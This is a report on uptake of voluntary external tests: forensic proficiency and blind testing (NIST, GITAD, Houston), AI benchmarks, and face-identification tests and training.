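# Why organisations do not take up external tests they are free to refuse

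## What are these testing schemes, and how is uptake measured?

Many kinds of skilled work have external tests, in which someone outside the organisation prepares cases with known answers, sends them in, and checks the organisation's answers against them. Medical and forensic laboratories have such tests, and versions of them exist for makers of face recognition software and AI models. The law requires some of these tests, but organisations are free to refuse the rest, and some do so even when the tests cost nothing.

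In an invented example, a small forensic laboratory signs up for a free exercise in comparing fingerprints. The kit arrives by post with ten pairs of prints, an answer form and a deadline eight weeks away. The laboratory has a backlog and nobody is assigned to open the kit, so it is still on a shelf when the deadline passes. The organiser's records show one enrolment, no result and no reason. They would look the same if the examiners had done all ten comparisons, disliked the outcome and not returned the form.

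### The tests and who runs them

A test is externally validated if people outside the tested organisation have checked that its scores track the ability it claims to measure. *Proficiency Testing in Forensic Science*, a paper from the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, defines an external test only by where it comes from and where the results go. A laboratory can buy a test from an outside firm without anyone having shown that its scores reflect ability.

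The most common form is the proficiency test, in which a provider sends the same or similar items to many laboratories and marks each laboratory against criteria fixed in advance. In US firearms examination, the provider is often a company, Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 CTS kit. Examiners received a bullet from a known gun, with three exemplars, and four questioned bullets. For each questioned bullet, they had to say whether the same gun had fired it, answering yes, no or inconclusive. None of the four came from the known gun, and one came from a plainly different type of weapon. About 19% of the answers on the three harder bullets were false matches, whereas CTS firearms tests usually show error rates of 1% or less. CTS posts reports of this kind, with each examiner's responses,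 on a public website.

Medical laboratories mostly use the term external quality assessment (EQA), but sources disagree about how it relates to proficiency testing. ILAC (2024), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until Global ACI took over its role in January 2026, gives the two terms the same definition word for word. The British accreditation body UKAS (2026), in a draft policy, treats EQA as a particular form of proficiency testing, one that often follows a sample from its collection through to the final report. *External Quality Assessment Program for Next-Generation Sequencing-Based HIV Drug Resistance Testing* instead lists proficiency testing as one of three EQA methods, along with rechecking old samples and visiting the site. Sack, Bossuyt and colleagues (2020), in *Quality and best practice in medical laboratories*, note that in some countries EQA means voluntary testing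 and proficiency testing means obligatory testing. This difference matters most for counting refusals, because a participation rate for "EQA" may describe voluntary testing in one country and legally required testing in another.

EQA results usually reach only a few parties. According to *Expert opinion on NSCLC small specimen biomarker testing*, a review of lung cancer testing, providers send each laboratory its own feedback report and may publish the best performers' methods for others to copy. If the laboratory is accredited, the accreditation body also takes an interest in the results. Patients and referring doctors are not normally involved.

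Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organisation is competent to carry out specific tasks. It is not itself a test; the body looks at procedures, staff and records as well as test scores.

Researchers, rather than commercial providers or regulators, run black-box studies. They give practitioners cases to which they themselves know the answers, and record the practitioners' conclusions without examining how they were reached. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* traces the use of these studies in forensic science to a 2016 report by a US presidential advisory council, which recommended them for methods that rely on subjective judgement, though the first large study of fingerprint examiners appeared in 2011. The studies produce an error rate for a group of examiners, so a laboratory that lets its staff take part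 contributes to knowledge about the discipline but may learn little about itself.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the standard definition by Raji and colleagues, in which a dataset and a metric together represent a task or ability. That claim needs validation, as it would for a test in any other field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 capability and safety benchmarks using outputs from 53 models, on the principle that two tests of the same ability should agree more closely than tests of different abilities.

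Almost anyone can run a public benchmark. A developer can run it on its own model and decide who sees the score. Third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer, can run it too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives them guidance on choosing among existing benchmarks. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The research organisation Epoch AI runs part of its benchmark collection itself and gathers the remaining results from elsewhere, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. Because outsiders can test a publicly available model without the developer's agreement, a published score doesn't prove that the developer took the test. Crime laboratories are different, since nobody can score a laboratory's examiners without its help.

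### Persons, laboratories and products

The meaning of a refusal depends on what the test would have measured. The forensic commission distinguishes competency tests, which show that a trainee has the knowledge and skill to begin casework, from proficiency tests, which check the performance of the whole service, including its equipment, procedures and training. The distinction is less clear in practice, since managers also use proficiency tests to monitor individual examiners, and Maryland's regulations define the term "proficiency test" to cover an individual or a laboratory.

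Some schemes test only a product, not the staff of the organisation that uses it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition software this way. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the procedure. A developer signs a participation agreement and submits finished software, at most once every four months. NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its machines as on the developer's, then runs the full test and publishes error rates and speeds. The programme now has two parts with new names, but NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page reports no change in the procedure for taking part. A police force that buys software with good scores has evidence about the software, but not about the officers who will look at the candidate matches and pick one.

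### Declared and blind tests

In a declared, or open, test, people know that they are being tested. In a blind test, the material reaches them looking like ordinary work. Some laboratories also call a test blind when the examiner merely does not know the answer, which is true of nearly every test. Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their examiners regularly, and most rely entirely on declared tests (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020, *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*).

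The Houston Forensic Science Center is one of the exceptions, and its firearms programme shows how much work blind testing takes. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes a quality division, separate from the examiners, that builds mock cases to resemble those the Houston police send in. Staff fire guns that the police have marked for destruction, or guns from the center's own reference collection, and put invisible ultraviolet marks on bullets so they can later tell which gun fired each one. They imitate the usual packaging and keep the mock evidence out of the national ballistics database. The target is about 5% of the section's monthly output, or one case a month. Over five and a half years, the examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions in 51 such cases, but they answered "inconclusive" for about two in five of the comparisons that had a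 definite answer. The center counts a technically sound inconclusive as satisfactory. Two examiners agree on every conclusion before it leaves the section, so the mock cases test the section's procedure more than any one examiner's skill.

Blind testing also changes who can refuse. An examiner can postpone a kit they know is a test, but only management can decline a blind programme, and the examiners may never learn that it did.

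### Three degrees of obligation

Some schemes are compulsory by law. US federal rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, sort tests by complexity. *Status of Quality Control for Laboratory Tests of Medical Institutions in Korea* explains that laboratories performing moderately or highly complex tests must take part in EQA, while simple, low-risk "waived" tests are exempt. A clinic that runs both kinds of test therefore has to take part for only some of its work.

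Other schemes bind only organisations that want accreditation. Under the UKAS draft, accredited laboratories are to take part wherever a relevant scheme exists, and applicants must perform satisfactorily, or properly correct whatever went wrong, before they gain accreditation. Laboratories still have some discretion. Under ILAC's policy, participation is mandatory when it is "available, appropriate and deemed necessary", and UKAS expects a laboratory to be ready to justify staying out of a suitable scheme. A laboratory's freedom to refuse depends on whether it can do without accreditation. Sack and colleagues note that most European medical laboratories must obtain it, and for them the condition works like a law. A forensic unit in a place with no such rule can avoid the tests by staying unaccredited. The US commission thought unaccredited forensic providers should do proficiency testing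 anyway, but its document included no means of making them do so.

The remaining schemes are wholly optional. Houston runs mock cases in addition to the declared tests that its accreditation requires. Black-box studies depend on willing examiners. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is a draft guide, released for comment, whose adoption is voluntary. Consistent practice in its field is "only beginning to emerge". Organisations can refuse schemes like these, and also accreditation-linked ones where accreditation is itself a choice. Skipping a legally required test is breaking a rule, which has different causes from refusing an optional one.

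### Counting uptake

*2021 to 2022 data from England underlines huge impact*, a summary on the national screening committee's blog, defines two measures that English screening programmes publish. Coverage is the share of eligible people who receive an adequate screen within a set period, and uptake is the share of invited people who do. The programmes invite about 15 million people a year, and about 10 million accept. For organisations, the share of everyone eligible is more useful. A testing scheme that invites 300 of 1,000 eligible laboratories and enrols 200 has a rate of 67% among those invited, but it has enrolled only 20% of those eligible. In this report, "uptake" means the share of everyone eligible unless stated otherwise.

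An organisation eligible for a test can stop at several points before publishing the result. It first has to know that the test exists. It then enrols, completes the test, acts on the result, and perhaps publishes it. The table follows an invented scheme through these steps.

| Step | Organisations | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | 100% |
| Aware of the test | not known | not known |
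| Enrolled | 200 | 20% |
| Completed | 50 | 5% |
| Acted on the result | not known | not known |
| Published the result | 10 | 1% |

Uptake of this scheme is 20% if measured by enrolment, 5% by completion and 1% by publication of results. The uptake gap is the difference between the number of organisations that could use a test and the number that do. If use means completion, the gap here is 950 out of 1,000. An outsider who sees only published results can identify ten participants but cannot tell the other 990 organisations apart. Of those, 800 never enrolled, 150 enrolled but sent nothing back (including the laboratory with the box on its shelf), and 40 finished but told nobody. Some of the 800 had never heard of the test, so they did not turn it down.

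The two unknown rows are typical. Organisers know who enrolled and who replied because they sent out the kits, but they need a survey to measure awareness. Finding out whether anyone acted on a result requires a follow-up check, which accreditation bodies carry out but the organiser of an optional exercise generally has no power to make. A laboratory may also take either of the last two steps without the other. It may retrain its staff after a bad score without publishing the score, or publish a good score and change nothing. Economists would expect nearly all laboratories to publish eventually. If good performers publish, people begin to assume that the rest have bad scores, so the next best publish too, and this continues until nearly everyone has published. The process is known as unravelling. It has not happened in the invented scheme, where ten of the fifty results are public.

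Enrolment figures can overstate willingness when they include organisations that were required to enrol. Suppose that 150 of the 200 enrolled organisations joined because their accreditation required it, and that no others in the field had to. Of the 850 that were free to choose, 50 enrolled, or just under 6%. Counting both groups together gives 20%, more than three times the rate among those with a choice.

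Often the denominator is missing. NIST's face recognition report of December 2019 covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, but it does not show how many developers stayed away. Limited capacity can also make uptake figures misleading. NIST (2026) launched a voluntary test of AI models in July 2026, the AI Technology Evaluation, which keeps its data hidden so that no model can have trained on it. It opened with three tests and the results of a single model, but the first phase will accept only "a very limited number" of further models, so developers may be absent because there is no room for them rather than because they declined. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, results will be public, so later phases will show who took part, but not who considered it and stayed out. Developers' own publications are limited in the same way. *Harder Than the Task*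 (2026) searched 267 release documents for benchmark scores, but such documents can show only the tests a developer chose to report.

Even an accurate uptake figure doesn't show how good the non-participating organisations are. The 50 that completed the invented test may be the confident ones, or the ones whose quality manager had time for it, in which case their average score is a poor guide to the other 950. This distortion, called self-selection, can also occur within a test. If participants answer the items they find manageable and leave the others blank, an error rate calculated only from the answered items will make their work look better than it is.

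## How often do forensic organisations take tests they could refuse?

In 2020 NIST offered a free test to anyone who examined phones or computers for evidence as part of their job. *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 394 people registered for a mock case involving a phone and 77 sent in answers, while 450 registered for one involving a hard drive and 102 sent in answers. About four in five registrants dropped out of each case, even though they had already filled in a consent form and a questionnaire.

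### The digital forensics test

Instructors at the US Secret Service wrote the phone case, which involved a Samsung Galaxy from the scene of a possible murder. The National White Collar Crime Center, which also trains examiners, wrote the hard-drive case, which involved a suspected theft of intellectual property. Participants downloaded a copy of the device's contents and a worksheet with 24 multiple-choice questions. An easy question asked which program the phone's user had used to discuss an illegal deal. A harder one asked when the user had last opened the Tor browser, which hides its user's identity. Participants chose their own tools and could skip any question without penalty. NIST expected each case to take about two hours.

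Participants returned 179 sets of answers. Fifty-three people finished both cases, so 126 different people finished at least one. NIST puts the total response at 511, which must refer to registrations because so few sets of answers came back. About a quarter of the people who registered therefore finished at least one case.

NIST calls 511 very low compared with its estimate that at least 11,000 organisations do digital forensic work. But the 511 are individuals, and several may have worked in the same laboratory, so dividing 511 by 11,000, which gives just under 5%, does not produce an uptake rate for organisations or for examiners. The e-mail addresses might have shown how many organisations took part, but some people registered from private addresses, and NIST erased the addresses after checking them. The 126 people who finished represent at most about 1.1% of the 11,000 organisations,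 assuming each came from a different one, and NIST regards 11,000 as a low estimate. About half the respondents worked outside the United States, so if the 11,000 counts only US organisations, the US share is lower still.

It is unclear how many of the absent organisations turned the test down, because nobody knows how many eligible examiners heard about it. NIST announced the study in a conference talk in February 2020, and again by press release and e-mail that June.

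NIST offers several reasons for the low numbers. The pandemic cancelled the in-person events where NIST had hoped to recruit. Many digital laboratories had more work than usual because computer crime rose over the same period. Some examiners and laboratories could not get permission from their organisation, and some stayed out because they worried about how the study would be used. Only the last two reasons describe a decision to refuse, and NIST does not say how common either was. It also considered a completion rate of about 20% normal for a voluntary study with easy registration, and in line with its other surveys.

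Some of the dropouts may have used the test. NIST noticed strong interest among respondents in keeping the case materials for private study. A registrant could download the phone's contents, work through the questions and never upload an answer, and NIST's figures would not distinguish them from someone who never opened the file. Examiners also gained little by uploading their answers. The consent form said that this was not a proficiency test, and NIST gave out no individual scores and published no answer key, so examiners could not find out how good they were by finishing.

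The people who finished were used to being examined. Of the 102 who completed the hard-drive case, 96% had been through a certification programme and 75% had passed a proficiency test in the previous five years. However, only 25 worked in an accredited laboratory, and 57 worked in a laboratory with fewer than five people. The average score was 19 out of 24 on the phone case and about 18.5 on the hard-drive case, and nobody got every question right. Certification was the only characteristic associated with higher scores.

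The good results on basic questions do not establish that examiners in the field correctly perform simple operations such as finding text messages, though NIST infers that they do. NIST says it does not know whether the participants represent the field, and they probably don't, because nearly all of them hold a certificate.

The demand for private study materials has a parallel in Britain. In May 2022 the Forensic Capability Network (FCN), which supports police forensic science, asked forces whether they would like a free package of "ground-truth data". These are devices and files whose contents are already known, so a digital unit can check whether its methods recover what is there. FCN had made the material for a project on child sexual exploitation cases. It asked each force to agree on its reply at management level, which would have produced a count of organisations, something the NIST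 study lacks. But the call was only for expressions of interest, and the package still depended on approval and funding. The call gives no response figure, and a force that did not reply had not yet refused anything. Each force would also have had to check the package against its own requirements and fill any gaps.

### A free DNA test that grew

Another free test has had much better uptake. GITAD, the Ibero-American Working Group on DNA Analysis, has run a proficiency test for forensic DNA laboratories almost every year since 1999. *GITAD 2020* (Álvarez, Haarkötter and colleagues, 2022) reports 8 participants in the first year, about 40 by 2010, and 58 in both 2019 and 2020.

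A laboratory at the University of Granada organises the test. Each year it e-mails GITAD's members and other public institutions that have shown interest, and those that reply by the deadline receive four bloodstains on cards. Granada has already typed the DNA in them. Participants must produce DNA profiles with their routine methods and send back the results. They can also try a harder "forensic sample", which changes every year. In 2020 it was a cigarette butt with a man's saliva on it. In 2016 it was pig's blood on a surface where someone had left DNA by touch, which could mislead laboratories into reporting that the blood was human. The test usually includes a statistical exercise too, such as assessing whether two people are half-siblings. Participants pay no fee, but they pay for their own chemicals and for travel to the annual meeting.

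Unlike NIST's participants, these laboratories learn how they did. Each gets a certificate showing how many DNA markers it typed correctly, and the organisers point out discrepancies and, where they can, the cause. The mistakes are also discussed at the annual meeting. In many years the most common mistake on the four bloodstains was copying a correct result wrongly onto the form. Some laboratories responded by having a colleague check results before they went out. A laboratory can therefore benefit from the exercise even if no outsider asks for its score.

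The certificate is also useful outside the group. Brazil recognises GITAD as an official proficiency test for its state laboratories, and a laboratory has to pass it before adding profiles to the national DNA database. YHRD, an international reference database of Y-chromosome profiles, also accepts it; contributors need both accreditation and a pass in a suitable test. In recent years Brazil has supplied 56% of the participants, or about 32 of the 58. A Brazilian state laboratory that wants to use the national database is hardly free to refuse. Without the Brazilian participants, about 26 remain, which is still three times the total in 1999. Official recognition therefore probably explains much of the current total, but it is unlikely to explain all of the growth.

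Álvarez and colleagues attribute the growth to the test being free, to laboratories wanting to belong to a network and do good work, and to their trust in the provider. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' own interpretation, and they do not report asking laboratories why they joined. Price cannot explain the contrast with NIST, whose test was also free. The pandemic does not fully explain it either. In 2020 GITAD's envelopes were quarantined for days and its meeting moved online, yet participation held at 58. GITAD had the advantage of writing to laboratories that already knew it, whereas NIST was recruiting strangers for something it had never done before.

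GITAD's 58 participants are those who registered, so they are comparable to the 511 who registered for the NIST study, not the 126 who finished it. The 58 are not all from separate laboratories, because one laboratory can enter several analysts and GITAD has only 31 member institutions. Álvarez and colleagues do not say how many public DNA laboratories could have joined, so their figures measure growth in participation but not the share of eligible laboratories that took part.

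Uptake of the optional parts of the test can be measured as a share of its participants. More than half usually attempt the forensic sample, and between 21% and 70% attempt the statistical exercise, depending on the year. These laboratories have already signed up, received the material and set aside time for it, yet in a typical year many of them skip a free exercise that would test them harder.

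### How many laboratories test blind

Blind tests are harder to obtain than either of these, because a laboratory generally has to build its own. The US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing, where appropriate, in 2009. In 2016 the presidential advisory council on science wanted it in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. The council did not call for making it a requirement because, it said, nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures. Accreditation does not require blind tests either.

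The case for blind testing rests partly on old evidence from other kinds of laboratory. Mejia and colleagues cite two studies from the 1970s, covering 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, which compared results on declared and blind samples. In both, laboratories missed more drugs when they did not know they were being tested. False positives went up in one study and down in the other. A 2001 study of two state laboratories that measured lead in blood also found more errors on the blind samples. The researchers suspected that staff took special care with samples they recognised as tests.

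The latest national figures on US crime laboratories come from a Bureau of Justice Statistics census of 326 organisations, some of which run several laboratories. Connor Brooks (2023), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*, reports that 98% of the organisations used declared tests and 10.6%, or about 35, used some blind tests. The bureau received replies from 293 organisations and weighted them to represent all 326. The table sets the 2020 results beside those that Mejia and colleagues give for 2014.

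| Run by | Organisations, 2020 | Used blind tests, 2014 | Used blind tests, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 40 | 39% | 26.4% |
| States | 113 | 5–8% | 1.9% |
| Counties | 102 | 5–8% | 10.9% |
| Cities | 71 | 5–8% | 15.2% |
| All | 326 | 10% | 10.6% |

The overall rate has barely changed since 2009, when it was also about 10%, and is lower than in 2002, when more than 20% of laboratories reported blind tests. The recommendations of 2009 and 2016 have had no visible effect on it. The presidential council had the highest hopes for the largest organisations, but only 7.8% of those with at least 100 staff (about three out of 41) used blind tests in 2020.

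The bureau advises caution with every 2020 breakdown except the overall rate, because some are based on ten or fewer laboratories. The 2014 and 2020 figures may also use different units. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a US research centre, describes the 2014 result as a share of 409 laboratories, whereas the 2020 census counted a system of several laboratories as one. A difference of a few percentage points between the two years may therefore not reflect a real change.

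State laboratories received almost 60% of all requests for forensic work in 2020, but hardly any of them tested blind (1.9% of 113, or about two organisations). Most American casework therefore goes through the group of laboratories in which blind testing is rarest, and the figure of one laboratory in ten overstates how much evidence is handled by laboratories that test blind.

Even the overall rate may be too high. The census figure shows whether a laboratory did any blind testing, but not how much. It also depends on what laboratories understand by "blind". Álvarez and colleagues call the GITAD exercise a blind test, although participants sign up for it and know they are being tested. If some crime laboratories used the word in the same way when they answered the census, fewer than 10.6% have programmes in which the examiner believes the test is a real case.

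### Making a blind case

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015, and by 2018 it aimed to mix about 70 mock cases a month into its casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the center's quality division makes the mock cases.

The division begins by inventing a case. It takes a case number from the police records system, a name and date of birth from a website that generates false identities, and a Houston address from an online map. It then adds an offence that suits the evidence. For a drink-driving case, staff buy tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's labels and seal the tubes in the kit that the police use. For a drugs case, they take seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. For a phone case, they buy a phone and send texts,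 make calls and search the web on it for a while so that it contains data to find.

The evidence then has to arrive in the usual way, so staff enter it in the police evidence system, carry it to the police property room and label it with a police barcode. Each request for analysis shows the name of the officer who made it, so several officers have allowed the quality division to submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time, in case an analyst calls with a question about the case. Since 2017 the laboratory's case-management software has let the division mark a case as a test without anyone else seeing the mark.

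Staff also have to keep invented people out of real databases. In fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave their own prints, which the local database holds under false names. The mock offences are always crimes such as burglary and car theft, because under its rules the laboratory sends prints from those crimes only to the local database. In DNA cases, the laboratory already compares unknown profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which stops mock profiles from reaching the national database.

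By the end of 2018 Houston had submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901, and analysts had recognised 51 as tests, about 6% of those completed. (The totals include about 40 second examinations of firearms evidence, in which the examiner knew about the arrangement but not the first examiner's conclusion.) Drug analysts recognised 31 of the 51. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, blood kits with consecutive case numbers in the same batch, and a crowbar with fingerprints in places where nobody would hold one. The center decided to encourage analysts to spot tests by giving them a Starbucks gift card for each correct guess. An analyst who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. Analysts must explain their suspicions either way, and the quality division uses the explanations from correct guesses to make more realistic tests.

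Hundl and colleagues report that all 901 completed cases were satisfactory, but the criteria are fairly lenient. A fingerprint-processing case counts as satisfactory if the analyst followed the right steps, even if no print appeared. The blind cases were more useful for exposing weak points in how work passed from one person to the next. In one case, a ticked box on an envelope of drugs requested fingerprint processing too. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the drug analysis went ahead, which ruled out looking for prints afterwards. The center added a third check. In another case, an analyst copied only part of the text messages on a phone, and the center rewrote its instructions.

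CSAFE summarises a later review of the fingerprint section by Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, which covered 376 prints from 144 blind cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the donor was in the database. When the computer search listed the right person as a candidate, examiners overlooked the match only twice, so most of the missed matches seem to have come from the search rather than the examiners' comparisons. A declared test that gives an examiner two prints to compare would not have revealed this problem, because it leaves out the search.

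### Why so few laboratories do it

Mejia and colleagues draw their list of obstacles from a meeting in Pittsburgh in 2018, at which managers from seven laboratory systems discussed blind testing with academic researchers. The obstacles fall into three groups. First, laboratories find it hard to produce and pay for convincing test evidence and paperwork. Second, they have to get the tests into the laboratory, keep track of them, prevent the results from going out as real reports and decide what to measure. Third, many people in the field are uneasy about a programme whose purpose is to find mistakes.

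Houston handled much of the practical work by working closely with one police department, which provides the case numbers, the drugs, some of the guns and the officers' names. Many laboratories have no equivalent partner. Allegheny County's laboratory, for example, handles evidence from more than 100 police agencies. A laboratory like that has to decide which agency to involve, then reproduce that agency's forms, packaging and usual kinds of crime. This may partly explain why so few state laboratories use blind tests, since they also tend to serve many agencies, while a city laboratory may serve only one.

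Where examiners discuss their cases with detectives, an officer may also let slip that a request is a mock case. Houston has case managers who act as intermediaries between the people requesting tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the Houston programme, treats this arrangement as a precondition for blind testing. A laboratory without such staff would need to reorganise how it receives work before it could submit its first mock case.

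Cost can be an obstacle to blind testing, but it varies widely by discipline. At the Pittsburgh meeting Houston's chief executive, Peter Stout, estimated that the center spends as much on blind tests as on declared ones, and most laboratories cannot double their testing budget at once. The accounts published by Hundl and colleagues are consistent with his estimate. In 2018 the center spent about $30,000 on supplies for blind tests and about $28,000 on purchased declared tests. Nearly all of the blind-test spending was on blood tubes for toxicology. Supplies for blind fingerprint cases cost $20 that year, compared with $6,060 for the declared tests, and those for blind firearms cases cost nothing. A laboratory could start with fingerprints or firearms for almost no money.

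A blind testing programme would still need staff. Five members of Houston's quality division share the work, with one doing most of it, and Hundl and colleagues conclude that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. They leave salaries out of their cost comparison. For many laboratories, staffing is the main difficulty. According to the census, half of the 326 organisations had fewer than 25 employees in 2020, and 72 had nine or fewer. Two full-time posts would be more than a fifth of the staff at a nine-person laboratory. A small laboratory would need far fewer mock cases than Houston, but it would have to make the same arrangements with the police and the databases before running any. At the end of 2020, crime laboratories also had about 1,500 unfilled jobs and about 710,900 requests that had been waiting for more than 30 days, so even a manager who believes in blind testing could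 put it off.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest laboratories did no better than average. The managers in Pittsburgh also talked about fear. Examiners in several disciplines have traditionally claimed error rates of zero, and a laboratory that finds mistakes may have to disclose them in court. Everyone at the meeting thought that a quality manager would need a senior champion to start a programme. Such champions may be hard to find. The participants had found scientists easier to persuade than law enforcement officials, and although Houston's chief executive is a chemist, most state and local laboratories are headed by a law enforcement official or report to one.

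The meeting produced a useful list of difficulties, but it cannot show which of them matters most. The seven laboratory systems that attended were recommended by people connected with the research centre, its advisers or the quality managers' association. CSAFE reports that they showed significant interest in blind testing, which is unsurprising because their managers had agreed to spend a day and a half discussing it. Laboratories that had considered blind testing and dropped it did not attend, so they could not explain their reasons.

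Management decides whether a laboratory uses blind testing, and examiners do not appear to be the main obstacle. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found no particularly strong feelings about blind testing overall. Examiners whose laboratories already used it were significantly more positive than the others, perhaps because people come to like it once they have tried it, or perhaps because laboratories with willing staff were the ones that adopted it.

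North Carolina's State Crime Laboratory uses only declared tests. In June 2024 its ombudsperson, Susan Brooks (2024), praised its technical work in *Report of the State Crime Lab Ombudsperson*. She listed the likely reasons other laboratories do not use blind tests: cost, extra staff, practical difficulties and a belief that the benefit is small. She recommended only that the laboratory look into blind testing, for instance by surveying the field to find out whether it was becoming accepted as best practice. If the 2020 census is still a fair guide, such a survey would find that about one laboratory in ten does blind testing, and that very few of those are state laboratories. A director who preferred to wait until blind testing was normal could take that result as a reason to keep waiting.

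## Do organisations that rely on face identification test their staff?

A test of face identification is far easier to run than a mock case in a crime laboratory. A computer can show the photographs and mark the answers, and no police force has to lend officers' names or seized drugs. If practical difficulty were the main reason for declining tests, passport offices and police forces should be more willing to test their staff on faces than crime laboratories are to run blind tests.

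### The task and the tests

Passport officers, border guards and police officers often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person. People do this well with faces they know and badly with strangers. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop of researchers, police and officials, describes an experiment in which people guessed how many individuals appeared in an array of portraits. The portraits showed two people. The average guess was seven, but colleagues of the two people all answered correctly.

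The Glasgow Face Matching Test measures how well people match photographs of unfamiliar faces. The short version has 40 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs show one person, photographed a few minutes apart with different cameras, and half show two different people. Everyone faces the camera with a neutral expression. Participants have no time limit and answer "same" or "different", so guessing would score about 50%. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 194 police trainees whose results serve as norms for the test averaged 81.3%. On average, they therefore got seven or eight pairs wrong, even though the pictures were much better than those from a security camera.

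Other tests cover different parts of the work. The Kent Face Matching Test, which is harder, pairs a good photograph with a less controlled one from a student identity card. The Cambridge Face Memory Test measures how well people learn new faces and recognise them later, a skill that matters more to an officer looking for a suspect in a crowd than to one checking passports.

Only researchers have a written promise that these tests are free. Burton, White and McNeill (2010), in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, offered the original free for research use, with instructions, scoring sheets and norms. White, Guilbert and colleagues, in *Glasgow Face Matching Test 2*, offer the newer version free for "scientific use", and the University of Kent's *The Kent Face Matching Test* page offers a free download for face-matching research. None of these terms mentions choosing or checking staff. The University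 of New South Wales accepts requests to use the second Glasgow test for professional purposes as well as research, but its *GFMT2 Database Access* page gives no price. Robertson and colleagues said that the three tests they used were available from them, and suggested that other agencies might use the tests in recruitment. A passport office could therefore probably get a validated test for little or nothing.

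### Experience and training as guides to accuracy

Passport officers get about one in five decisions wrong on pairs like those in the Glasgow test, as do university students. Experience does not seem to help. Robertson and colleagues cite a study of 49 passport officers with up to 21 years of service, which found no correlation between length of service and accuracy. But the officers differed widely. When they compared a photograph with a live person, some were right every time and others only 70% of the time. An office that knew its officers' scores could assign the checks to the most accurate.

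In that live task, officers accepted 14% of fraudulent documents and rejected 6% of valid ones, according to *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019). The paper also cites a study in which passport officers searched for a person among faces picked out by recognition software, as they do in their daily work to detect identity fraud. Officers were wrong in more than half of their decisions, no better than untrained novices, and a NIST score for the software would not measure these errors.

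Forensic facial examiners are an exception. They make slow, feature-by-feature comparisons, often for criminal investigations, and generally do better than novices. It is unclear whether this is because of training, mentoring by senior colleagues or ability they had before they were hired.

Most other staff depend on short courses. Towler and colleagues collected materials from eleven such courses, nine from government agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US and two from a private biometrics company. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Only two mentioned studies of error rates, and fewer than half stated that the task is difficult. The international guidelines for such courses cite no research showing that the recommended training works.

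The researchers then tested four of the courses. Participants took face-matching tests before and after a course, and a control group took them before and after some other activity. If a course works, its trainees should improve more than the controls.

| Course | Trainees | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 students | 30 | No improvement on any of three tests |
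| Half a day, in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency | 42 | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three days, in person | 32 staff of a UK police service | 20 | Improvement on the Glasgow test, none on a casework test |

The evidence against the one-hour courses is strong, because the data were 33 to 111 times more likely if those courses had no effect than if they had one. For the half-day course, the data were 5 to 14 times more likely if it had no effect. About half of its trainees had taken an earlier course, which could have hidden a benefit for beginners, but the result was the same among the 99 who had not.

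After the half-day course but before the second set of tests, 93% of trainees said the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group, who had taken a course on conflict resolution. An agency that judged the training by its feedback forms would have kept it.

The three-day course is harder to assess. Its trainees reached 93% on a shortened Glasgow test, a small but significant gain. On the casework test, which paired good photographs with poorer ones such as stills from security cameras, the trainees scored 72% after the course, against 71% for students who had not taken it. With only 32 trainees, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The police service had supplied the casework test and already used one version of it as a feedback exercise in the course. It therefore had a way to test its staff on realistic material, whether or not it kept the scores.

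### What organisations use in place of a test

Towler and colleagues report that many organisations treat attending a course as evidence of competence. The courses they tested qualified people within their own organisations to make identification decisions in policing, border control and passport issuing. Courts also accept training as evidence of expertise. The 2020 workshop unanimously rejected this approach and concluded that only proven performance on the relevant task should make someone an expert.

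A record of past identifications can also mislead, although it seems closer to proven performance. Davis (2021), in *CCTV and the super-recognisers*, reports that London's Metropolitan Police noticed that about 25 of its 48,000 staff were making a substantial share of its identifications from security-camera images. The force came to call such officers super-recognisers, a term psychologists had coined for people with exceptional ability. Davis, a psychologist at the University of Greenwich, tested 36 officers who had each made at least 15 identifications in a year. Most scored higher than the control group. Many of the lowest scorers said their 15 identifications were of suspects they knew well, often the same person several times. The record can also miss talent. One officer had never identified anyone from an image before she took the Greenwich tests and joined the force's specialist unit,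 and she later spotted a man wanted for serial sexual assaults in a rush-hour crowd.

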